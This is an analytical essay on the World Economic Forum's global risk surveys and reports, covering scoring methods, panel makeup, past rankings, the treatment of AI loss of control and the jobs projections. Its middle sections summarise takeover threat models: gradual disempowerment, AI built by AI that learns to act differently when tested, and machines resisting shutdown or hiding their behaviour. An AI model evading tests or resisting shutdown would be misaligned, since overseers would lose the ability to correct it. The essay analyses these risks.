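An average also treats every step on the scale as the same size, so going from 6 to 7 counts as much as going from 1 to 2. The Forum labels only the two ends, so respondents decide for themselves what the numbers in between mean. Two people could agree about how bad human extinction and an economic depression would be, yet one might reserve 7 for extinction and give the depression a 3, while the other gives both a 7 because both would be terrible.

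A short scale with a maximum score causes little trouble for most of the list. Few people could estimate the deaths or lost output from 33 different risks, but most can judge whether pollution is a bigger problem than inflation, and a short scale lets them do it quickly. The harm from inflation is also limited, so a maximum score doesn't hide much. It hides more about loss of control, because some people who worry about that risk think it could be worse than everything else on the list combined.

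The ceiling also limits the ten-year average. The 28% of respondents who gave AI a 7 could not score it any higher, so the average can rise only if less worried respondents raise their scores. Even if an AI system escaped its developers' control next year and did serious damage, and this convinced all of the 28% that the danger was a hundred times greater than they had thought, the average would stay at 5.28 if no one else changed their answer. The two-year average has much more room to rise, because only 4% of respondents gave AI a 7.

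### Severity and probability

The phrase "likely impact" can mean the impact a risk would have if it occurred, or the impact one should expect after allowing for the chance that it never occurs. The two readings give similar scores for a danger that is already present, such as extreme weather or pollution, but can give very different scores for one that has not yet happened.

Suppose everyone on a panel thinks there is a 20% chance that people will lose control over AI within ten years, which would deserve a 7, and an 80% chance that AI will do only minor harm, which would deserve a 2. Members who ignore the probability and score only how bad loss of control would be answer 7. Those who weight each score by its probability answer 3 (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2). If half the panel reads the question each way, the average is 5, with half the scores at 7 and half at 3. These are the same numbers as for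 the panel divided over loss of control, although here everyone agrees about the risk.

Now suppose new evidence persuades everyone that the chance is 40%. Those who allow for probability raise their score to 4, and the rest stay at 7. The whole panel thinks the danger has doubled, but the average rises by only half a point.

The ceiling makes this worse for unlikely catastrophes. Suppose a respondent thinks that human extinction would be a thousand times as bad as a deep recession, and that AI has a 1% chance of causing it. By her reckoning, that chance is ten times as bad as a recession that is certain to happen. But if she allows for probability on the Forum's scale, a 1% chance of a 7 adds at most 0.06 points to a score that would otherwise be 1. Because she has to answer in whole numbers, she would give AI a 1 and the recession perhaps a 5.

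The Forum had already used the words "likely impact (severity)" in its survey of September and October 2023, so all three editions with a separate AI item share this ambiguity. A survey of similar size can measure probability separately. For the United Nations' 2026 Global Risk Report, some 1,300 respondents rated how likely, severe and imminent each of 28 risks was, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026).

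The time periods are open to interpretation too. The Forum asks about impact over two years and over ten. Since the ten years include the first two, the total impact over ten years can't be smaller. Yet the average score for geoeconomic confrontation is lower for ten years than for two, which suggests that at least some respondents are judging how bad things will be around 2036 rather than the total harm until then. A respondent who expects AI to do great damage in 2029 and then come under firm control could give it a high or a low ten-year score, depending on how she reads the question.

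### What respondents can write in

In the 2026 survey, respondents could explain in a free-text field why they had picked a particular risk as the most likely crisis of the year. When they scored severity, they could also nominate any risk they thought was missing from the list of 33. Someone who feared losing control over AI could therefore have said so in either place.

The Forum explains how it turns picks into percentages and scores into averages, but describes no such step for the written answers. The chapters of the 2026 edition include neither the explanations nor the nominated risks. The roughly 50 people who picked AI as the most likely crisis of 2026 may have explained why, but readers can't learn whether they expected a market crash, an election full of deepfakes or a system that no one could shut down.

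The survey of September and October 2024 had more room for written answers. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), respondents could add their own crisis under "Other", and anyone who gave a risk a 7 still got a follow-up question. Neither appears in the method for 2026.

Written answers could still change the list if enough people nominated the same missing risk and the Forum added it. The Forum's staff may well read the nominations with this in mind. But the Forum added only one new risk for the 2025 edition, "Online harms", in response to "observed trends in technological advancements", and did not mention nominations as a reason.

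The Forum could publish the nominations fairly easily by grouping answers that express the same idea and printing a count for each group. A low count for loss of control would still be hard to interpret. The Forum asks for risks that are missing from the list, and a respondent who thinks "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" already covers loss of control has no reason to nominate it.

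## Who answers, and what such panels have missed

The World Economic Forum draws the GRPS panel from its "extensive network" of decision-makers and thought leaders. Of the 1,302 people whose answers it used for the 2026 edition, 38% work in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society, 10% in government, 10% in international organisations and 5% elsewhere. About 60% are men, and just over half are 50 or older. By region, 37% live in Europe and 19% in Northern America. Only 6%, or about 80 people, live in Eastern Asia, which includes China, Japan and South Korea.

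The ranks therefore describe the views of people whom the Forum knows and who chose to answer. Its method notes give the number of responses but not the number of invitations, so readers can't work out how many people declined. The panel's size also changes, with about 800 people answering the survey for the 2020 edition and more than 650 for the 2021 edition. A risk may move up or down between editions partly because different people answered.

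### Specialists and generalists

The Forum records each respondent's area of expertise but leaves it out of the published profile of the panel, which covers gender, region, age and type of organisation, so readers can't tell whether 20 or 200 of the respondents work on AI.

The World Economic Forum gives every respondent the same weight in the global rankings, so an epidemiologist's score for AI counts as much as an AI researcher's. Large groups also have more influence than small ones. If all the business respondents raised their score for a risk by one point, its average would rise by about 0.4, compared with about 0.1 if all the government respondents did so.

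Because the survey weights all respondents equally, its averages can hide what a small group of specialists thinks. The published ten-year average for AI is 5.28. If 55 of the 1,105 people who scored severity were AI specialists, that average would result whether they all gave AI a 7 and everyone else averaged 5.19, or they all gave it a 3 and everyone else averaged 5.40.

There are still good reasons to weight all respondents equally. The Forum wants to compare 33 risks, and nobody is an expert on all of them. Specialists may overrate the danger they study, or underrate it because their careers depend on the technology. To give specialists more weight, the Forum would also have to decide who counts as an AI specialist, and an engineer who builds models and an economist who studies automation know very different things.

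The Forum could avoid these problems by publishing the specialists' scores separately, as it already does for other groups. Its breakdown by age shows that respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards 10th over ten years, while the whole panel ranked them 20th. A similar breakdown by expertise would show whether people who work on AI rank it differently from everyone else, but not whether they had loss of control in mind.

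### How business leaders rank AI

The World Economic Forum ran the latest EOS between March and June 2025. It gave business leaders a list of 34 risks and asked them to choose the five "most likely to pose the biggest threat to your country" over the next two years. It ranked the risks in each economy by how many people chose them. The results came out in early December 2025, and the 2026 results do not appear to be out yet.

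Across all 116 economies, executives mostly chose economic and social risks. Marsh's *Global risks for business* lists the top five as economic downturn, unemployment, inflation, insufficient public services and debt. Risk & Insurance's *Business Leaders Elevate Social and Technology Risks Alongside Economic Concerns* (2025) reports that in the G20 group of large economies, misinformation replaced debt and entered the top five for the first time.

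The AI item did not make either list, but it reached the top five in 20 economies and came first in three of them.

| Rank of the AI item | Economies |
|---|---|
| 1st | Germany, Kuwait, Viet Nam |
| 2nd | Ghana, Saudi Arabia |
| 3rd | Indonesia, North Macedonia, Oman, Rwanda, United Arab Emirates |
| 4th | Georgia, Malaysia, Philippines, Thailand, United States |
| 5th | Belgium, Kenya, Kosovo, Romania, South Korea |

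The 20 do not include the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India or Singapore. Mainland China, one of the two leading countries in AI, does not appear in the results at all.

German executives put AI first over two years, while the GRPS panel put it 30th over the same period. Geoeconomic confrontation, which the GRPS panel ranked first, reached executives' top five in only 16 economies. The results differ partly because the surveys ask different questions. An executive who expects AI to damage her country's industry can name it in the EOS even if she thinks the world as a whole will cope, but on the GRPS she would have to score its global impact.

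The other risks that executives chose give some idea of what they meant by AI. In Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam, the top five also include an economic downturn and a decline in health and well-being. The remaining places covered areas such as supply chains, public services and pollution. Executives who named AI alongside these were probably thinking of trouble for jobs, companies or public life at home. Some may have feared that nobody could control the technology, but a ranking of five risks can't show that.

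The national ranks are also less precise than they look, because an average of about 95 people answered in each economy. If 25 out of 95 choose AI, a second random group of the same size would typically differ by about four people, which could easily change the ranking.

How the Forum's partners find respondents may also affect the results. The market research firm Dynata is the partner for 12 of the economies, including Germany and the United States, and AI reached the top five in five of them. AI reached the top five in 15 of the other 104, where the partners are mostly universities, business associations and government agencies. The difference could be chance, or arise because most of Dynata's 12 economies are rich, but it is still a reason for caution about Germany's first place.

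### Why a short list of national threats favours nearby dangers

If every executive in a country considered loss of control over AI the sixth most serious threat, none would choose it, because each can choose only five. The World Economic Forum would then record it as tied for last place. On the GRPS, people with the same opinion could at least give AI a high score.

The question also asks executives to consider how likely a threat is. An executive who sees a 60% chance of a recession within two years and a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe has good reason to choose the recession, even if she thinks the catastrophe would be much worse. She can choose only five risks, and inflation, unemployment and debt are also options.

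Critical change to Earth systems ranked 3rd on the GRPS panel's ten-year list but did not reach the top five in any economy in the EOS. Extreme weather, which is more immediate and visible within a country, reached the top five in 15. Many executives may well worry about both, but the slow, worldwide danger disappears from the results when they have to choose five national threats for the next two years. A gradual loss of control over AI would be at least as hard to detect with this question.

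Infectious diseases reached the top five in only two economies, Kyrgyzstan and Liberia. Liberia was one of the countries hit hardest by the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which some of its executives probably remembered.

### Infectious disease before and after Covid-19

The World Economic Forum published *The Global Risks Report 2020* on 15 January 2020, when doctors in Wuhan were already treating patients with what became known as Covid-19. Respondents had rated each risk from 1 to 5, once for its likelihood over the next ten years and once for its impact. Infectious diseases ranked 10th by impact and did not make the top ten by likelihood.

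In a separate question, respondents said which risks they expected to increase in 2020. Economic confrontations ranked first, with 78.5% expecting an increase, and uncontrolled fires ranked tenth, with 70.7%. None of the top ten was a disease. More than 200 members of the Global Shapers, the Forum's network of young people, also answered the survey. Like the main panel, they put infectious diseases in their top ten risks by impact but not by likelihood.

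A year later, infectious diseases and livelihood crises were the leading risks that respondents expected to threaten the world within two years, as Reuters' *Epidemics lead world's biggest short-term risks* (2021) reported. By then the pandemic had been under way for about a year, and lockdowns and job losses had made livelihood crises just as visible as the disease.

Because the Forum scored likelihood and impact separately in 2020, readers can see that respondents knew an epidemic could do great damage but mistakenly thought other dangers were more likely. Today's single severity score combines the two, so if people lost control over AI next year, nobody could tell from the 2026 scores whether respondents had thought it improbable or harmless.

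The 2020 and 2021 editions are part of a longer pattern.

| Edition | Where infectious disease ranked |
|---|---|
| 2007 and 2008 | In the top five by impact, as "pandemics" |
| 2015 | 2nd by impact |
| 2020 | 10th by impact, outside the top ten by likelihood |
| 2021 | 1st among two-year risks |
| 2026 | 27th over two years, 22nd over ten |

The Forum warns that risks may not be strictly comparable across years, because it has changed its definitions and the list of risks. Even so, the rises in the rankings are easy to connect with events. Infectious diseases were in the top five in the 2015 edition, which appeared during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and were out of it again a year later.

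Concern about pandemics has also fallen outside the Forum's panel since Covid-19. The United Nations' 2026 survey, which covered 155 countries, found that the perceived importance of biorisks and new pandemics had fallen more than that of any other risk. Some of the decline may be reasonable, since scientists can now develop vaccines faster and other dangers have grown. But people also seem to worry less about pandemics as the last one recedes.

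### Crises that the rankings anticipated or followed

Respondents have sometimes identified a risk early. In the 2007 edition, they ranked a collapse in asset prices first by impact and among the five most likely risks, more than a year and a half before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. They ranked it first by impact again in 2008, although the American mortgage market was already in trouble by then.

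But a crash in asset prices is a familiar danger. Investors still remembered the collapse of internet shares in 2000, and anyone could follow house prices. The panel's success in 2007 shows that it can take a recurring danger seriously before it returns, but is weaker evidence that the panel can recognise a danger that has never occurred.

The cost-of-living crisis is a clear example of the ranking following events. It ranked first among risks for the next two years in the 2023 edition, after prices had surged in many countries during 2022. The Forum did not add it to the list until that edition, so earlier respondents could not have scored it under that name. By the 2025 edition, the two-year top ten no longer included any economic risks.

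The panels partly anticipated trade conflict. According to the World Economic Forum, geoeconomic confrontation ranked 9th on the ten-year list in both 2022 and 2023, before the tariff disputes of 2025. On the two-year list, it rose eight places to first only in the 2026 edition, after a year of uncertainty over trade policy. Even then, respondents had answered before Donald Trump's trade talks with his Chinese counterpart in October 2025, his attack on Venezuela and his declaration that he intended to annex Greenland (Insurance Journal, 2026). In this case at least, the ten-year list gave an earlier warning than the two-year list, though that warning came after the United States and China began imposing tariffs on each other in 2018.

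A ranking can also look right for the wrong reason. In the survey for the 2020 edition, 72.8% of respondents expected the risk of a recession in a major economy to increase that year. Several major economies did fall into recession, but the cause was a pandemic, which the panel hadn't considered especially likely.

### What a missed event proves

The World Economic Forum answers the charge that it missed the pandemic by saying that the Global Risks Report "does not offer predictions" and that it describes a range of possible futures so that people can prevent or manage them. The survey measures perception, as its name makes clear. On this view, the 2020 edition accurately reported the opinions of about 800 people, who were more worried about other risks than about a pandemic.

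Even as a forecast, a low rank can be correct for an event that later happens. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic is 2% in any year. The chance of at least one within ten years is then about 18%, and a panel would be right to rank more likely dangers above it, whether or not a pandemic followed. If the list contains ten unrelated dangers, each with an 18% chance, the chance that at least one happens within the decade is about 87%. Critics will therefore usually be able to point to a danger that happened despite being unlikely.

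A proper test would need many more cases than these. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as each risk happening, then check whether highly ranked risks happened more often than low-ranked ones. This is difficult with current editions because respondents give no probabilities. Counting the crises that happened would not be enough, because a highly ranked risk that never happened might have been a false alarm, or governments might have prevented it.

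The rise and fall of infectious diseases in the rankings is better evidence of how the panel judges risk than its single miss in 2020. An epidemic in progress is a good reason to expect more harm over the next two years but a weaker reason to change a ten-year judgement, although respondents may have learned something lasting about weak health systems from Ebola. If respondents had been judging mainly the long-term chance of a pandemic, infectious diseases would probably not have ranked 2nd by impact in 2015 and left the top five a year later.

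The Forum's defence also limits what can be concluded about AI from the ranks. If 10th place by impact in January 2020 was not a forecast about pandemics, then AI's 30th place over two years is not a forecast that it will be safe until 2028, and its 5th place over ten years is not a forecast of disaster. But the Forum publishes the ranks for decision-makers, and a minister could easily treat a low rank as a reason to wait.

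Loss of control over AI is harder for such a panel to judge than a pandemic was. Before 2020, respondents could remember earlier epidemics, and the survey listed infectious diseases as a separate item. It has no item for loss of control, which has never happened on a large scale, so a low score could mean only that respondents had no example to think of. Still, respondents can look beyond recent disasters. In the autumn 2023 survey, they ranked AI 6th over ten years, when most of the harms they feared had yet to occur. The ten-year list is therefore more likely than the two-year list to give early warning about AI.

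## What the written chapters add

The GRPS can record only concerns that fit its list of risks, but in the written chapters the World Economic Forum's staff can discuss any danger they think important. According to the Forum, Mark Elsner and Grace Atkinson led the core team that developed the 2026 report. They collected contributions from 161 colleagues in the Forum's specialist centres and community meetings, who drew on private interviews and workshops with outside experts.

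The World Economic Forum also thanks an advisory board of 25 people, including the historian Niall Ferguson and the technology writer Azeem Azhar. It thanks a second outside group made up of chief risk officers from companies such as Nestlé, BlackRock and Aramco and from bodies such as UNICEF. Nobody in either group is listed as working for a leading AI developer, although some of the people the Forum interviewed may have worked for one. The Forum doesn't say who contributed which passage, so readers can't tell whether a warning about AI came from a specialist in a workshop or from a member of staff.

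A chapter can therefore name loss of control, but it can't show how many people are worried about it.

### Jobs, purpose and war

Section 2.7 of the 2026 edition, "AI at large", covers AI over the next ten years under three themes.

The first is jobs. The Forum cites its own forecast that new jobs will outnumber lost ones by 2030, then a more pessimistic estimate that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. In its worst case, productivity and unemployment rise together. Competing governments hold back from regulating, companies use AI to replace workers rather than to help them, and old jobs disappear faster than new ones arrive. People with less income then spend less, which could cause a recession, and governments already deep in debt collect less tax and have little money to respond. The Forum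 expects the political reaction to be strongest if managers and professionals lose their jobs, because they have more access to politicians and the media.

The second theme is purpose. Even if governments replaced lost wages with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, people might still miss the identity and company that work gave them. The Forum cites research linking unemployment to depression and anxiety even in countries with welfare states. It also worries that people will lose skills by relying on AI as a "second brain" and that AI companions will make them lonelier. Another worry is that deepfakes will leave voters unable to agree on basic facts, so politicians could dismiss real scandals as fakes.

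The third topic is military use. An automated early-warning system might mistake a missile test for an attack and prompt another country's AI to respond, starting a conflict before any leader could step in. Keeping people involved reduces this danger but creates others, since someone could fabricate orders or battlefield footage and officers might trust an AI system too readily. The Forum thinks each major power will deploy military AI quickly and with less testing, for fear that its rivals will go first. It also warns that small groups could use AI to design biological weapons.

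Most of this is displacement, misinformation and misuse. The early-warning example is closer to loss of control, because events move too fast for leaders to decide anything, but it is still an accident, not loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' strict sense.

### The "ultimate threat"

The World Economic Forum writes at the end of the theme about purpose, just after discussing deepfakes, that "the ultimate threat to societies is a loss of control to AI systems". Two paragraphs follow, the first on a slow shift of power from people to AI and the second on AI systems that develop other AI systems. They total about 145 words, roughly a twentieth of the section and less than a third of the length of the military theme.

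Someone who skimmed the report would probably miss the passages on loss of control. Section 2.7 opens with three headline points, which cover unemployment, loss of purpose and military escalation but not loss of control. The introduction that follows mentions it in one sentence, about an "extreme scenario" in which people cede control over many aspects of society to AI. In the key findings at the front of the report, the Forum describes the section as covering labour markets, societies and global security. Its press release explains anxiety about AI in nearly the same words. "Societies" could include loss of control, but few readers would guess that.

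The recommendations, under the heading "Actions for today", don't mention loss of control either. The Forum advises governments and businesses to pay for retraining, watch for trouble in labour markets and politics, support people who lose their jobs and educate the public about AI. The closest it comes is calling for countries to agree on minimum standards of safety and transparency, especially for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems. Such standards might slow the transfer of decisions to machines, and the Forum compares the cooperation they would need to cooperation on nuclear and biological weapons. But it doesn't suggest limiting what AI agents may do on their own, or requiring developers to show that they can shut a system down.

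The imbalance may simply reflect the available data. The Forum can cite figures on unemployment and on voters' fear of deepfakes, but there are no statistics on large-scale loss of control because it has never happened. Still, a reader who accepts that loss of control is the ultimate threat will find almost no advice about it.

### How people could lose control without a revolt

The first of the two paragraphs relies on a single paper. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over their civilisation even if AI systems never conspired against them and each system did what its owner asked.

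Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But the researchers think a less visible cause matters more, which is that these institutions need people to function. Shops stock coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay because employers need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century.

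Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a ruler who treats the population badly enough risks losing revenue or having the army refuse orders. As evidence that this dependence matters, Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, so they need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. In culture, harmful ideas have been somewhat self-limiting, because a community that adopts a ruinous belief tends to fail and the belief fades with it.

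AI could remove the need for people in the economy, the state and culture. A company that has a person approve every decision will lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, and a state that keeps AI out of its army or civil service may fear falling behind its neighbours. So managers and ministers hand over one task after another, often for sensible reasons. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people have less money to influence what companies produce. A government has less reason to care about voters if most of its revenue comes from AI profits, and less reason to fear them if its police and surveillance are automated. Ideas that AI systems write and pass to one another can persist without people believing them.

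Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford basic goods because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could be effectively irreversible and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

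Economic growth could hide relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking other quantities, such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

An obvious objection is that people would notice they were losing power and stop it. Millions of workers would lose their jobs long before governments could do without them, and they could use their votes to demand taxes on AI or a ban on some of its uses. The disruption could also slow AI, since it is harder to build data centres in a society in turmoil. *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios leave little room for either possibility. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanism behind them, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power.

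Kulveit and colleagues reply that the institutions people would use to resist are under pressure themselves. Companies that profit from AI can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, much as the tobacco industry did for decades. Using one institution to correct another can also move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state instead of employers, which gives the state economic power over them.

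This reply makes it plausible that resistance would fail, but doesn't show that it would. The tobacco example supports both sides, because many governments did eventually restrict smoking. Much depends on whether most people lose their jobs before or after AI takes over tax collection and policing. If they lose them before, the state will still need their taxes and cooperation, so they will have much more bargaining power. Nobody knows which will come first, and the order could differ between countries.

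The World Economic Forum's summary leaves out most of this reasoning. It says that AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure will take over human functions and that the balance of power will shift, but not that institutions have served people partly because those institutions needed them. Without that step, readers may wonder why a machine that does someone's job would also reduce that person's influence over the government.

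The omission also hides a conflict between the Forum's remedies for job loss and the threat it calls ultimate. The Forum describes a basic income funded by AI's profits as the best case for the unemployed, and recommends more support for people who lose their jobs to technology. Kulveit and colleagues would see a danger in this, because it makes people dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. The danger is not a strong reason to refuse a basic income, since people without wages will need an income anyway. But a good policy against displacement could still make a gradual loss of control more likely, and readers can see this only if the two harms are kept separate.

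Other researchers have since tried to model how AI could erode human agency over time. According to *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026), RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux worked on one such model with the mathematician Alvin Moon.

### Companies that no longer understand their systems

In the second paragraph, the World Economic Forum warns that technology companies could stop understanding their own AI systems as they use AI agents to build new ones. Progress would also speed up, leaving people less time to develop the technical skills and regulations needed to keep up. The endnote cites a 2024 RAND commentary.

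For example, a company might let agents suggest changes to how a model learns, test each change, and keep those that raise the model's scores. An engineer can read the first change and work out why it helped, but after several hundred she may know only that the scores went up. If one of the changes also taught the model to behave differently when it detects a test, that might not show up in the scores, and nobody at the company would know where to look.

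Specialists disagree about how serious this is. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025 and found that AI was already an integral part of research at leading AI companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming and will weaken people's ability to understand and control AI, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

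The second view has some merit. Compilers have long translated programmers' code into machine instructions, and few programmers read the output. They don't need to, because a compiler follows fixed rules and makes the same translation every time. An AI agent chooses between approaches in ways its developers did not specify, so the comparison weakens as agents make more of the decisions.

A company can switch off a model it doesn't understand, though it may not know when it should, so not understanding a system is different from losing control of it. The two paragraphs in the Forum's report describe people slowly giving up power or losing track of what they have built. Neither mentions an AI system that hides its behaviour or resists being shut down, which is the core of active loss of control and which the Forum had discussed nine years earlier.

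### AI in earlier editions

The Forum wrote about extreme risks from AI well before AI had its own item in the survey. The 2015 edition named AI and synthetic biology as fields where new capabilities could have effects that nobody foresaw at the time of invention. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, quoted the Forum's warning that "some of these risks could be existential".

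The 2017 edition went much further, with a special GRPS module on 12 emerging technologies. The World Economic Forum's *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017) reported that respondents saw AI and robotics as having the greatest potential benefits, the greatest potential negative effects and the greatest need for better governance. Respondents were optimistic about technology overall. On average across the 12 technologies, they put the likelihood of benefits at 55% to 75% and the likelihood of negative consequences at 25% to 45%.

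The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2017* has a chapter on AI, "Assessing the Risk of Artificial Intelligence". In it, the Forum wrote that "some serious thinkers" feared a superintelligence whose goals might not be compatible with the continued existence of humankind. It said no such system existed, but that the spread of narrower systems was increasing the risk that they would act unpredictably or outside human control. It cited the sudden stock market crashes of 2010 and 2015 as examples of unexpected effects. It also reported a proposal to run AI systems in a "sandbox" with no connection to the outside world, but noted that some commercial systems already depended on the internet.

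A box in the chapter by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained how people might lose control of AI. Developers give a machine an objective and let it find ways to achieve it. If they state the objective badly, the result may be something nobody wanted, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. The mathematician Alan Turing had suggested turning off the power at strategic moments, but Russell thought a superintelligent machine would probably have taken steps to prevent that. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it by watching them. Such a machine might let people switch it off, because it would know that it could be wrong. Russell acknowledged that people are inconsistent and often act against their own interests, so their behaviour is a poor guide to their values.

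The 2017 edition therefore describes active loss of control more clearly than the 2026 edition does, even though AI was far less capable then. The 2026 edition is better on gradual loss of control. The 2017 edition has only a few lines on that, about the danger of depending entirely on systems whose decisions people don't fully understand.

In the 2024 edition, the AI section is mostly about whether the technology would put "its concentrated owners" in charge, though its title, "AI in charge", suggests loss of control. The World Economic Forum argued that a few companies would dominate AI because of the cost of chips, data and talent, that poorer countries would fall further behind, and that military AI could escalate a conflict by mistake. Loss of control appears in a single sentence, about new risks from self-improving models that people allow to control more and more of the physical world.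 Yet the policies discussed in 2024 suit that danger better than those discussed in 2026. They include licensing the most powerful models, restricting access to computing power, making companies disclose incidents, and creating an international scientific body for AI like the one that advises governments on climate change.

A year later the World Economic Forum warned against complacency about AI, but discussed it mainly as part of other subjects, such as political polarization and biotechnology (in a section called "Losing control of biotech?").

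The Forum's treatment of loss of control has varied a lot between editions, while the survey has defined its AI item the same way since 2024. Changes of author and the arrival of chatbots, which gave the Forum more immediate harms to write about, could each explain some of the variation.

### What the press reported

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) mentions superintelligence in its executive summary as well as in its AI chapter. The summary describes the chapter as covering machines with greater general intelligence than people and the transfer of decisions from humans to AI. The magazine The New Economy quoted the sentence about superintelligence under the headline *Artificial intelligence could pose an 'existential threat'*.

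Coverage of the 2026 edition focused on trade conflict and discussed AI in more general terms. Brewer and Handley's CNBC story, *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business*, presented the downsides of AI as a major risk for executives. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* gave the rankings for misinformation and quoted the Forum's managing director, Saadia Zahidi, on "unchecked technology". The Tribune's *Global risks enter "Age of Competition" as geoeconomic tensions dominate 2026 outlook* opened with "accelerating technological disruption", along with polarization and rivalry between states. The summary at the top of New Kerala's *World Enters "Age of Competition" as Geoeconomic Tensions Top 2026 Risks* named AI and misinformation as growing technological risks.

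Misinformation is the only specific harm in that list that people commonly connect with AI, and none of the headlines mention loss of control. The sample is small and mostly short news stories, so longer articles may have gone deeper. But the Forum had given journalists little reason to look for it. The New Zealand site Scoop carried the Forum's press release, which doesn't mention loss of control. Elsner (2026), who heads the Forum's work on global risks, introduced the report in an article whose opening summary mentions misinformation but not AI.

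## How the jobs projection is calculated

The World Economic Forum averages people's scores to produce its risk rankings, but for the Future of Jobs Report it converts employers' expectations into a number of jobs worldwide. From employers' answers, the 2025 edition projected that 170 million jobs would be created and 92 million displaced by 2030. *The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, published on 3 December 2026, projects 217 million created and 128 million displaced by 2032.

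The Forum explained the calculation in an appendix to the 2025 edition. The 2027 edition has the same broad design. According to Makhana Mornings' *What the WEF's 28% India job churn estimate actually means* (2026), the Forum again surveyed mainly large employers, between May and September 2026, and left out small firms and informal work.

### A survey of large companies

For the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum told its survey partners, many of them universities, research institutes and employers' associations such as Waseda University in Japan and the Confederation of Indian Industry, to approach the largest companies in each economy by revenue or staff. It set the threshold at 500 employees. Chief executives and heads of personnel, training and strategy answered the survey's 38 questions.

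The 1,043 companies that responded have an average of about 13,500 employees. Each company could list itself under up to ten economies and three industries, so one multinational's answers can count in ten national results. The sample isn't random, because the partners chose whom to approach and the companies chose whether to answer.

Because the survey leaves out small firms and informal work, it can miss work lost to AI. Freelance writers and translators have seen demand fall because of AI, but they have no employer who could fill in the survey. A translation agency with four staff could also close because of AI without affecting the results.

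### From four groups to a percentage

Each respondent sorts job roles from a standard list into four groups:

- main roles that the company expects to grow over five years
- main roles that it expects to decline
- main roles that it expects to stay stable
- roles that are small now but strategically important and growing

Respondents can list up to five roles in each group, so they can name ten growing roles but only five declining ones, and there is no group for small roles that are shrinking. This may tilt the answers towards growth, though probably not by much, since small roles employ few people.

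Respondents next estimate what share of their workforce belongs to each group and how much the growing and declining groups will change. The Forum describes these as estimates for whole groups, so a hospital company that lists nurses and data analysts as growing would give one growth figure for both.

The Forum then combines the answers for each role. Here is a simplified example with an invented role, the "claims handler", who processes insurance claims. Suppose 100 companies name the role and claims handlers make up the same share of staff in each.

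| Companies' expectation | Number of companies | Average change | Effect on the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 30 | +20% | +6% |
| Stable | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Declining | 50 | −30% | −15% |
| All | 100 | | −9% |

Each row's effect is the average change multiplied by the fraction of companies that expect it, so the growing companies add 30/100 × 20%, or 6%. *Net growth* is 6% minus 15%, or −9%. *Labour-market churn* is the sum of the two effects without the minus sign, or 21%.

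The Forum also weights each company's answers by the share of its own staff in each group, so a company with 600 employees can count as much as one with 600,000.

Churn counts jobs added as well as jobs removed, though it is easy to misread as a layoff rate. In an example from Makhana Mornings, a company with 100 jobs adds 18 and removes 10, so its churn is 28% even though it ends up with 108 jobs. The Forum also leaves out the ordinary turnover of people who change employers for personal reasons.

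### From a percentage to a number of jobs

The Forum converts percentages into numbers of jobs using employment data for each occupation from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. If the world had 10 million claims handlers, growth of 6% would create 600,000 jobs and a decline of 15% would displace 1.5 million, for a net loss of 900,000.

Each company's answer has a large effect at this stage. If ten of the 100 companies changed their answer for claims handlers from stable to declining, and expected the same 30% fall as the others in that group, the decline would be 18% instead of 15%. The projection would then show 300,000 more jobs displaced worldwide.

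The ILO's data has no breakdown by occupation for China, so the Forum assumes that China's workforce has the same mix of occupations as the rest of the world. This raises the number of employees from 2.18 billion to 2.76 billion. If the Forum scaled up every occupation equally, the assumption accounts for about 36 million of the 170 million new jobs. China could easily have more factory workers and fewer office staff than the Forum assumes, in which case the totals for those roles would be wrong even if every employer's forecast were right.

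The projection excludes roles that too few companies named. The remaining roles cover 1.18 billion employees, so the other 1.58 billion, or 57% of the total, have no projection. The published totals are consistent with a base of 1.18 billion.

| | Jobs (millions) | Share of 1.18 billion | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 170 | 14.4% | 14% |
| Displaced | 92 | 7.8% | 8% |
| Net growth | 78 | 6.6% | 7% |
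| Churn | 262 | 22.2% | 22% |

The World Economic Forum describes these as percentages of "today's total employment", which is misleading. The net gain is 2.8% of all 2.76 billion employees. If employment in the roles without a projection fell by 5%, the loss of 79 million jobs would cancel the whole gain. Elsewhere in the same edition, the World Economic Forum is more careful and warns that its conclusions cover selected segments of the workforce and "should not be treated as comprehensive".

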